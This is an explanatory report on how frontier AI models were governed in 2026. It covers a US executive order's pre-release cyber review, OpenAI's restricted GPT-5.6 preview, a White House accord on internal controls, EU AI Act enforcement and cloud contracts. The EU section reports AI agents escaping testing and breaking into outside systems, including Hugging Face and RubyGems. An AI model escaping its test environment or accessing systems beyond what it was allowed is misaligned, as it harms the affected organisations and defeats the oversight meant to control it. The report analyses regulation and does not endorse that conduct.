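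Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer's planned release to the other trusted partners, though press accounts often describe them as the last month before public launch. The order doesn't limit how long a model may stay with those partners, so a developer can't use it to work out the latest date for the model's public release.

The order's threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the review could also fall short if a major developer declines to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

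Section 3 ends with a clause saying that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The administration gave up little by including it because, as Just Security argues, it could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute, and the order invokes none. The clause also applies only to section 3. Another part of the order preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including Commerce's power over exports. That part also denies everyone the right to enforce the order in court, so a developer that felt it needed permission after all could not sue under the clause.

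### What happened to GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to make its GPT-5.6 models available to everyone on 26 June. The Commerce Department had issued its order on Anthropic's models two weeks earlier, and the new framework was not due for another five weeks.

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a limited preview for "a small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared ...". OpenAI said it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities, and was limiting the release at the government's request. It said this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI accepted the delay because it considered this the best route to a wider release while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process".

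The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* relays reporting by The Information on an internal question-and-answer session and a memo by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman reportedly told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis" and that he hoped for a broader release a couple of weeks later. The request came out of talks with two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. After OpenAI had shared its plans for the limited release with senior officials, Commerce Secretary Lutnick reportedly called Altman and warned him not to go ahead until more agencies had approved.

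The two accounts differ on whether the government could block individual customers. If OpenAI only told the government who its partners were, it still chose them, but if officials had to approve each customer, they had a veto. Altman's public comments support the leaked version. TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reports that he wrote on X that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers". Gorge News Center's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) also describes the roughly 20 partners as approved by the administration. OpenAI did not name any of them, so outsiders can't tell whether they were the infrastructure companies that the order was meant to help. The only source for Lutnick's call is The Information's reporting.

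Officials made the request without finding that GPT-5.6 was dangerous enough to be a covered frontier model, since the framework for making that finding did not yet exist. In OpenAI's own tests, the model fell below the company's critical cyber threshold. It found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI conceded that such tests can't capture every way of using a model, and gave that uncertainty as one reason for a phased release.

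On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to proceed, and general release followed on 9 July after a 13-day preview.

### How a request becomes a licence

Licensing normally rests on a law that forbids acting without a licence, but a de facto system can exist without one if developers expect to be worse off for going ahead without approval. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026), Adam Conner argues that the June order on Anthropic's models implicitly threatens every later frontier model. He accepts that no single step created a licensing regime, but thinks the steps together amount to one.

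Roughly, a developer facing such a threat gains by accepting a two-week preview if the chance of an export order, multiplied by the number of days it would last, exceeds 14. This assumes that a day off the market costs the developer the same whatever the reason. If OpenAI had expected an order to last 18 days, as the controls on Anthropic's models eventually did, it would have gained by accepting only if it thought an order more than about 78% likely. But on 26 June Fable 5 had been offline for two weeks, with no announced date for its return. A developer that expected a 60-day shutdown would gain by accepting if it thought an order more than about 23% likely.

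The real figures are probably lower still, because a shutdown after launch cuts off customers who have already built on the model, which harms them more than a delay before launch would. The threat also works even if the export order would be illegal, because a lawsuit would probably take longer than the two-week delay from complying. And as long as the government only makes requests, there is no order for a judge to strike down.

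The government's request changed OpenAI's plans. Announcing the limited preview, Altman called it "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had intended an open launch. OpenAI has not said it complied out of fear, and it had other reasons to cooperate, including its Pentagon contract and its own doubts about the model. But if the report of Lutnick's call is accurate, the warning came from the official who had signed the order against Anthropic.

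Critics on the right reached the same conclusion as Conner. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order a de facto involuntary licensing regime. Its writer had already made that argument when Trump signed the order, before anything had happened to Anthropic. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that the administration was deciding "company by company who gets access", with no law or oversight. Conner's worry about favouritism goes further. Nothing published would stop an administration from naming only one political party a trusted partner before an election, or from holding back one developer's model while clearing a competitor's.

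### The case for a check before launch

Those who favour review can point to Anthropic's experience without it. Officials reportedly raised no objection to Fable 5 before its launch, then restricted it three days later. A settled process would have required someone in government to examine the model and give an answer before launch, which is when most developers would prefer to hear objections.

The state also knows things that developers do not, such as which foreign intelligence services are probing which networks. A few weeks is a short wait for a model that took many months to build, if the delay lets a utility fix its software first. Some of Trump's supporters thought a voluntary check was too weak. Axios reported that two weeks before he signed the order, more than 60 of them urged him to have the most dangerous systems tested and approved before release.

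Developers mostly accept testing; Altman's complaint was about who chose the customers. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) describes the companies' different proposals. OpenAI wants Congress to replace separate state laws with a single national standard. Anthropic wants compulsory testing and would let the government block a high-risk model. Google proposes an independent body, backed by industry and supervised by the federal government, to verify voluntary safety audits.

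Developers stand to gain mainly predictability, which they had little of in June. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, described "this opaque, almost vibes-based system" in remarks to Politico that PYMNTS relayed. He blamed officials who had dismissed the risks and so had not hired the experts needed for the work. A Senate letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) argued that clear standards would strengthen national security, because companies and customers would know the rules while the government could still act quickly against real dangers. GPT-5.6's thirteen-day review suggests that review can be fast, but the next developer can't learn from one quick review what officials will look for.

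### The unpublished framework

The framework that was supposed to supply those rules was ready on time. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, officials briefed representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft.

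tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian article that relays Axios, says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already commented on a draft. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported on the day of the briefing that these companies had not seen the framework's details. Both reports can be true if the text changed after the draft. It may still not have been final, because people at the meeting reportedly discussed whether they needed another meeting to settle details.

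According to people who attended, the framework covers only closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, and officials said they would not test open-weight models for now. An early check matters most for open-weight models because their release can't be undone. Attendees also said that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Bessent and Lutnick jointly led the process in August.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework's text in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. It also wants to know which companies take part and what legal authority the framework rests on, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The government answered on 30 October that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages, according to *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework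 Records* (2026) by Bot Mutiny, a small news site. That article describes the government's letter and index, which Protect Democracy posted. One record is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

The government cited three exemptions for withholding the framework, covering classified information, material protected by another statute, and privileged discussions within government. The first is a little surprising because an official had told Axios in August that the White House would not necessarily publish a document just because it was unclassified, which implies that at least some of the framework was unclassified. The government also maintains that it can't separate out any part for release. It may have good grounds for the other two exemptions, but it will find it harder to describe the framework as an internal discussion if it showed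 the same text to a dozen companies.

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists what remained unknown in mid-October, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether participating developers may still share models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, for example, because its AI Security Institute also tests frontier models.

### Whether secrecy favours large developers

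On 9 September, more than two dozen groups, ranging from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer organisation Public Citizen, asked Trump to publish the framework. In their letter (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), they accepted that the government might have to withhold parts of it, but warned that sharing it only with the largest companies could entrench them. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the conversations. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, also argues that secrecy favours the largest companies, based on the list of who attended.

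The advantage exists but is probably small at present. A company that has read the framework knows when to approach the government, what access to prepare and how long to allow before a launch, while one that hasn't must decide whether to volunteer for the process without knowing its terms. But few small developers build models that would pass a cyber threshold set with Mythos in mind, and those that publish their weights are exempt for now. The large closed developers bear the delays. Secrecy would most hurt a new company with a closed model that was about to catch up with them.

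Officials have good reason to keep the benchmark secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them and so avoid review. That reason hardly applies to the seven pages of procedure. Publishing those pages would help outsiders check whether officials treat competitors alike, which large developers have as much reason to want as small ones.

### GPT-6 Astra

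OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, went through the review before its release. It was the first model OpenAI itself had classed as having critical cyber capability. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*, citing Axios, reports that Altman called the process productive and said the review was not mandatory, "but we of course did it". OpenAI began a phased rollout on 3 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*).

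Altman's "of course" is consistent with de facto licensing, but a responsible company might say the same about a model it considered this dangerous. In his reported remarks, Altman did not say how long the review took, whether the NSA's director designated Astra a covered frontier model, or whether officials had any say over its first customers. He did not repeat his June complaint about the government picking customers.

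Anthropic promised in June to give government testers early access, and that promise applies whether or not the company joined the framework. For other developers' models, outsiders depend on what each company chooses to disclose, because the government has not published a list of participants.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a second voluntary arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The White House published this one. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers of control:

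- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether it breaks into computer systems that it has no business in.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the work and receives reports from everyone involved.

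The Accord and the order's review differ in almost every respect:

| | Review under Executive Order 14409 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A single model | A company's controls |
| Timing | Before release | Throughout training and deployment |
| Examiner | Government agencies | The company, its auditor and its board |
| Risks | Cyber capabilities | Cyber, biological and chemical threats, and models that act in unintended ways |
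| Published terms | The order, but not the framework | The Accord |
| Say over launch | Early access for government and a part in choosing partners | None stated |

The Accord therefore does not replace the review, and a developer can be subject to both. It covers risks the cyber benchmark misses, and it applies during training, when an accident could happen long before launch. But under the Accord, the government examines nothing itself, and the company chooses its own auditor. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* notes that companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

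The Accord left its timetable open, and members of the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December to set one. According to a White House statement reported by Reuters (CNA, 2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its internal controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim to have" its board committee meet to review compliance.

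Oddly, the auditor arrives up to a month before the standards are due. An early auditor could help write them, but it would then be checking its own work. Because the standards are internal, six companies could each meet their own and still differ greatly in how carefully they monitor their models.

### If a signatory fails

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and its published terms contain no penalty. A company that hasn't hired an auditor by New Year's Day will have broken a public promise, which journalists and competitors can easily point out. The companies promised only to aim for a board committee meeting by the end of January, so missing that date would not clearly break a promise. The most important failure would be controls that are documented but don't work. Mainly the auditor and the board would see that failure, and the four layers include no duty to tell the public.

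In July 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic and others made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration on security testing, information sharing and related matters. How they have kept them gives some idea of what to expect. In late 2024, shortly before the change of president, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep the commitments, and only some said yes. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* also cites an MIT Technology Review assessment that found progress on testing and cybersecurity but more work to do on public reporting. Companies seem to have made the most progress on the commitments that served their own interests.

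The government has more leverage this time. The Accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law, so widespread failure would strengthen the case for compulsory audits. An agency could also decline to buy from a company whose controls had failed, and Commerce could send the company an export-control letter, as it did to Anthropic, without having to show that anyone had broken the Accord. No text ties a particular failure to a particular penalty, so the consequences for a signatory that fails will depend largely on how the administration regards it at the time. A company on good terms with the White House might get an extension, while another might be ordered to shut down its model for the same lapse.

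## The European Union's conditions for general-purpose AI models

The European Union has published its conditions in the AI Act, a law it adopted in 2024, whereas American officials review new models under a framework they have not published. The Act covers general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do many different tasks. Any company that offers one in the EU has to comply, wherever it is based. The EU has leverage over these companies because it controls access to a market of about 450 million people.

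The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers and restrict their models. By early December it had penalised neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, though it was reportedly planning formal proceedings against both.

### What a developer must do to sell in Europe

The duties apply to developers that place a model on the EU market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this means making it available there for the first time, whether as a download, through a cloud service or inside an app. Internal use can also count, for example if the company needs the model to provide a product or service to others.

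The European Commission's *Article 53* lists four duties for every developer of a general-purpose model:

- Keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities on request.
- Give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do.
- Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect owners who reserve their rights.
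- Publish a summary of the content it used for training, following the AI Office's template.

Developers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there before they launch. Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. A developer such as DeepSeek therefore can't avoid those duties for a very powerful model by publishing its weights.

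artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out further duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay and protect the model and its data centres against attack.

The Commission presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second at peak. If each runs at 40% of that speed in practice, 10,000 of them would reach the threshold in about 29 days. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It may argue that its model is less capable than expected for that amount of computation, but if the Commission disagrees, the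 duties apply from the moment the model reached the threshold.

A developer can predict how much computing power a model will use before training ends, but this figure is less reliable as a measure of danger. Engineers who have learned to save computing power could build a very capable model below the threshold, though the Commission can still designate such a model as posing systemic risk. A company that only adapts someone else's model usually avoids the developer's duties, because the Commission's guidelines apply them only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.

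### Inspections, restrictions and fines

The AI Office can demand documents, run its own tests on a model and order a developer to correct problems (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). If that isn't enough, the Commission can require the developer to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). The office has few inspectors, so it needs other people to report violations. Businesses that build on a model can complain to the Commission about its developer, and employees can report anonymously (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026).

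The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can be fined for breaking the Act's rules, and ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* also lists as grounds giving misleading answers to an information request and refusing access to a model.

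A developer with a turnover of €40 billion last year would face a maximum fine of 3% of that, or €1.2 billion. For a start-up with a turnover of €200 million, 3% would be only €6 million, so the higher limit of €15 million applies, which is 7.5% of its turnover. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Using the preceding year's turnover also favours companies that grow quickly. If the larger developer's turnover has since doubled to €80 billion, its maximum fine is only 1.5% of its current turnover.

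Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine. For the larger developer, whether it would depends on how much it sells in Europe. If a fifth of the original €40 billion comes from the EU, a ban would cost it about €22 million in sales a day, and the lost sales would exceed the maximum fine after 55 days. The actual loss would be a little smaller because the developer would save the cost of serving those customers, but some of them might not return after the ban.

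### The Code of Practice as a bargain

Much of the Act is too general to follow without further guidance. A developer may know that it must "assess and mitigate" systemic risks without knowing which tests will satisfy the AI Office. To provide guidance, the EU published a voluntary Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. Independent experts drafted its three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the companies that signed.

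A developer that signs the code of practice commits to specific measures and can rely on them to demonstrate compliance. One that doesn't sign must show compliance by "alternative adequate means", and risks the Commission finding them inadequate. Signing does not make a developer legally compliant, though. The AI Act gives a formal presumption of conformity only to developers that follow an official European technical standard.

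Signatories also got a year of leniency, which ended on 2 August 2026. The AI Office promised that, until then, it would treat those that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Signing may also make a failure easier to prove, because a regulator can compare what a company did with what it promised. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators make this comparison for OpenAI and Anthropic, which have committed to reassess risks after serious incidents and to add safeguards when risks become unacceptable.

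In July 2025 xAI signed only the Code's safety and security chapter. It said that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation, and that the copyright provisions went too far. Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond what the Act required.

| Developer | How it shows compliance on transparency and copyright | How it shows compliance on safety and security |
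|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | The Code | The Code |
| xAI | Its own adequate means | The Code |
| Meta | Its own adequate means | Its own adequate means |

Kaplan's objection has some force. If a voluntary code demands more than the law, and the Commission judges companies that did not sign against it, they will find it hard to avoid extra demands that no parliament voted for. The Commission could answer that Meta remains free to propose another way to comply, and that refusing the Code does not reduce its duties under the Act. Meta's choice makes most sense if it expected to comply at lower cost in its own way, or did not want to make commitments that the Commission could hold it to.

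### The first requests for information

The AI Office used its new powers within a month of receiving them. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal requests in late August 2026. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients.

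OpenAI and Anthropic received more specific questions in October. Both had disclosed in July that their models had escaped testing and broken into other organisations' systems. An OpenAI agent attacked Hugging Face, and Claude accessed three organisations' systems during security tests. According to a Euronews report described in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), the companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, which it judged insufficient, so it sent formal requests.

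The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European companies, and how the developers had since changed their risk assessments. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the Commission received the replies on 24 November. Citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, or perhaps in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

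According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped from testing and interacted with RubyGems, a site for sharing software. A missing report is easier to prove than an inadequate risk assessment, provided the reporting duty applied to a model in testing.

### Does the Act reach a model in testing?

The Act excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, this exclusion appears in both the definition of a general-purpose model and the provisions on the Act's scope. A developer could therefore argue that the Act does not apply at all to an unreleased model that escapes from a test.

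The Commission has given more than one answer on when the duties on advanced models apply. It told Soares that they run from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* took a narrower view, saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model got out and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

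The narrower view fits the text poorly, though it sounds sensible. The exclusion depends on whether the company has placed the model on the market, and breaking into someone's computer is not the same as offering them a product. The wider view has better support, because Article 55 requires developers to deal with risks that stem from a model's "development". Developers can reply that the word still has a purpose if it covers only the development of models they later release. The exclusion would not apply if the escaped model was already on sale in Europe.

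Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the AI Act, have said that current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase" (The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*). They want the rules to cover this phase, but a developer's lawyers could quote their statement in court to argue that the rules currently don't. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

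The companies can also argue that the Commission can't fine them for what they did before 2 August 2026, when its powers to enforce these rules began. The Hugging Face attack and Claude's three break-ins all came to light before that date. The companies may still have broken the law, because the duties themselves had applied for a year by then. The Commission may have asked what they have changed since the incidents partly to get around this defence, since a risk assessment that was still inadequate in October would be a failure after its powers began.

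### What each choice has led to

OpenAI and Anthropic ran into trouble despite signing the Code. Having signed may still help them, because the incidents happened during the year in which the AI Office had promised to assume good faith. But that promise covered commitments under the Code, and the Commission could say that it did not extend to breaches of the Act.

Meta does not seem to have faced visible consequences for refusing to sign the Code. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, mentioned Meta and Google DeepMind as well as OpenAI and Anthropic when she spoke about developers losing control of their agents, according to Punto Informatico. The proceedings reported in December concern only two companies, both of which signed the Code, but the seriousness of their incidents explains the proceedings better than their signing does. The Commission has not named the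 companies it wrote to in August, so outsiders can't tell whether Meta had to justify its alternative to the Code.

xAI's best-known dispute with Brussels has nothing to do with which chapter it signed. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X, the social network that uses xAI's Grok, over sexually explicit images made with the tool. It did so under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms, as The Brussels Times' *EU opens fresh probe into X over sexually explicit images* reports. A developer that also owns a large platform can't limit its exposure to the EU through its choices about the Code.

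The companies asked about training content in the August requests had neither published a summary nor joined informal talks. Talking to the AI Office early may therefore matter more than signing, at least for avoiding a formal letter.

### Withholding products from Europe

Companies can also refuse the EU's terms by keeping a product out. Several did so before the duties on general-purpose models began, and most of them came back:

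| Product | What the company did | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Left out the EU when it opened the service to about 180 countries in May 2023 | Launched in the EU in July 2023 |
| Meta AI, an assistant | Postponed its European launch in June 2024 | Launched a text-only version in March 2025 |
| Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features | Held it back from EU iPhones, a decision announced in June 2024 | Released it there in spring 2025 |
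| Meta's Llama models that handle images | Denied licence rights to EU residents and companies in September 2024 | Repeated the exclusion for Llama 4 in April 2025 |

Privacy regulators prompted the first two delays, and Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, for its delay. These cases therefore show how companies respond to European digital law in general, and they don't prove that the AI Act has driven a model away. They suggest that a company with a consumer product to sell in Europe usually wants to return within a year, after making some changes.

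Llama was different because Meta gave the models away, so excluding European developers cost it little direct revenue. Its licence still let Europeans use products that other companies had built with the models. The harm to European firms was also limited because they could build on Mistral's or Alibaba's models instead. But each firm that did so became less dependent on Meta, so the exclusion probably weakened Meta's position with European developers over time.

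Leaving the EU market altogether would be much more expensive for a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which sells access to its models. If the hypothetical developer makes €2 billion in profit on its €8 billion of European sales, it should stay unless complying costs more than that each year. It can still delay a new model or feature in Europe, which costs much less than leaving. Delay gives it some leverage, because the Commission would have to explain to European businesses why their American competitors had better tools.

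### What Brussels and Washington can threaten

The EU's best argument for its approach is that the terms are public. The same law applies to American, Chinese and European developers, and they knew their duties a year before the Commission could enforce them. The Commission must give written reasons for its decisions, and developers can challenge those decisions in court. Anthropic, by contrast, had a few hours' notice of the American order in June. The developers' best reply is that a published law can still be unpredictable, as the dispute over testing shows.

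A ban is the EU's strongest threat, but it is less credible than a fine because banning Claude or ChatGPT would also hurt the European companies that rely on them. Europe could probably withstand the loss of one model while its competitors stayed on the market, but a ban on several leading developers at once would hurt it badly. The Commission also has limited staff to build a case. The New Indian Express reports that the AI Office has around 125 employees, which Benifei considers far too few.

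Europe also depends on American companies for much of its software, and on Nvidia for most of its advanced chips. KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reports that the EU now sees its reliance on companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft as a vulnerability. In August 2025 the EU said in a trade statement with the United States that it planned to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips. Within days President Trump threatened new tariffs and chip export limits against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. That December the US Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named Mistral as a possible target. Such restrictions would harm a European company and weaken one of the EU's alternatives if its relations with American developers broke down.

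American pressure has not stopped the European Commission from enforcing the EU's other digital laws. In July 2026 it fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses until December 2027 and August 2028, but European businesses had also asked for more time, so it is hard to say how much American pressure contributed. The duties on general-purpose models, which fall mainly on large American companies, took effect on schedule. American pressure may affect the size of the Commission's fines more than its decisions to investigate.

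The US government can limit European oversight more directly by deciding whether Europeans get access to a model at all. Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* reports that, after the American export orders, the EU's cybersecurity agency needed months of negotiations before it could test Anthropic's Mythos. An EU official admitted that this could happen again. The AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a model on the EU market and fine a developer that refuses. But the Commission's testers are foreign persons under American export law, so an order like the one in June would forbid the developer to give them access without a licence. The developer would have to break one government's rules to obey the other's, unless the US government granted the licence or the Commission agreed to wait.

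## Compute contracts between AI developers and their cloud providers

A cloud provider can set conditions on a developer through a contract, without having any legal power over it. Microsoft became OpenAI's only cloud provider in 2019, and their contract later also limited where OpenAI could sell its models and who else could use its technology. By April 2026 OpenAI had negotiated an end to nearly all the exclusive terms, helped by other companies that wanted to supply or fund it.

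### What providers got for their money

Cloud contracts are usually confidential, but in 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about theirs. Its staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), describes the companies' partnerships mostly as they stood in September 2024. The FTC blacked out many passages, so it is often unclear which contract a term comes from.

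Cloud providers got back much of the money they invested in AI developers. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic. Before receiving the second half of that money, Anthropic had already committed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud. Google had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic, which had committed to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud. FTC staff call this "circular spending" and suggest that it reduced the providers' risk. One provider noted internally that if its partner defaulted, it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself.

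The providers' control rights varied. Amazon and Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic, Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and at least one provider was entitled to advance notice of important decisions. At least one contract also restricted releases by requiring the developer to keep the models on the provider's cloud equivalent to those on its own service. The developer could not launch a new model on its own service first or reserve a better version for its direct customers.

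Providers also learned a lot about their partners. At least one could see a developer's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends, and another planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. One provider regarded its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. Access to a partner's information gives the provider an advantage that Nash's model leaves out, because the provider knows how badly the developer needs its next contract, while the developer may know much less about the provider's costs. A provider can also share what it learns with others, as Amazon did with its warning about Fable 5.

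The providers' best argument is that they took a large risk early. Microsoft built OpenAI a supercomputer in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and had invested $13.75 billion in the company by October 2024. It would have had much less reason to do so if OpenAI could have taken the resulting business to Amazon. Developers also got discounts and engineering help that many smaller companies could not. The developers' best reply is that they had few other places to go, so their consent is weak evidence that the terms were fair.

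In their report, FTC staff did not judge whether any of this was illegal. The law firm Troutman considered the report's significance uncertain under the Trump administration (*Cloud and Competition Policy*, 2025). British regulators had opened and later closed investigations into Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google. Competition law therefore did little to loosen these contracts, and OpenAI had to negotiate looser terms itself.

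### How OpenAI renegotiated with Microsoft

Microsoft initially had a very strong fallback. In November 2023 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". OpenAI, by contrast, had nowhere else to run its models.

Under an unusual clause in the contract, Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI as capable as people at most kinds of work. The companies rewrote the terms three times in 15 months.

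| Date | What Microsoft gave up | What it kept or gained | OpenAI's alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | The exclusive right to supply new capacity | A right of first refusal, and exclusive hosting of OpenAI's API | Stargate |
| October 2025 | The right of first refusal, and exclusive hosting of products outside the API | A stake of about 27%, a licence to 2032 and $250 billion of Azure purchases | Stargate, AMD and other suppliers |
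| April 2026 | The exclusive licence and exclusive hosting of the API | A non-exclusive licence to 2032, first release on Azure and a capped revenue share | Amazon |

An API (application programming interface) lets other companies' software send requests to a model. Azure is Microsoft's cloud.

The change in January 2025 came with Stargate, a data-centre venture that OpenAI set up with partners including SoftBank and Oracle. Microsoft (2025) described its new position as a right of first refusal, meaning that OpenAI could get more capacity elsewhere only if Microsoft declined to supply it. Such a right weakens a developer's alternatives even if the holder never uses it, because a rival provider may not want to spend months preparing an offer that the holder can then take over.

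Microsoft also approved OpenAI's plan to build its own capacity, mainly for research and training. That let OpenAI train models on other companies' machines while its API customers stayed on Azure. Microsoft avoided part of the cost of training and kept the business of serving paying customers.

By October 2025 OpenAI wanted much more compute than Microsoft was likely to provide. Axios' *What to know about OpenAI's new deal with Microsoft* (2025) reports that OpenAI had committed to $1.4 trillion of infrastructure spending, far more than Microsoft would want on its balance sheet. OpenAI's law firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, lists an agreement to use six gigawatts of AMD chips among the company's deals. The right of first refusal was less valuable to Microsoft because it could not have matched most of these offers.

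Microsoft could also trade its support for OpenAI's plan to restructure its profit-making arm. According to the terms Microsoft (2025) published, it received a stake worth about $135 billion, nearly ten times what it had invested by October 2024, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. If OpenAI's planned spending of $1.4 trillion includes that purchase, Azure's share was about 18%.

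The new contract allowed OpenAI to do several things the old one had restricted. OpenAI could now release some open-weight models, develop certain products with other companies, and serve American national security customers through any cloud. It gained this last right four months before its Pentagon agreement. Microsoft could now also pursue AGI alone or with another partner.

### The end of the AGI clause

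The AGI clause had let OpenAI threaten to end Microsoft's exclusive rights by declaring that it had built AGI. The two companies could have spent years in court over whether the declaration was correct. The October terms required an independent panel of experts to verify any such declaration. They also extended Microsoft's licence for models and products to 2032, whether or not OpenAI reached AGI by then. A declaration could still end the revenue share and Microsoft's exclusive hosting of the API.

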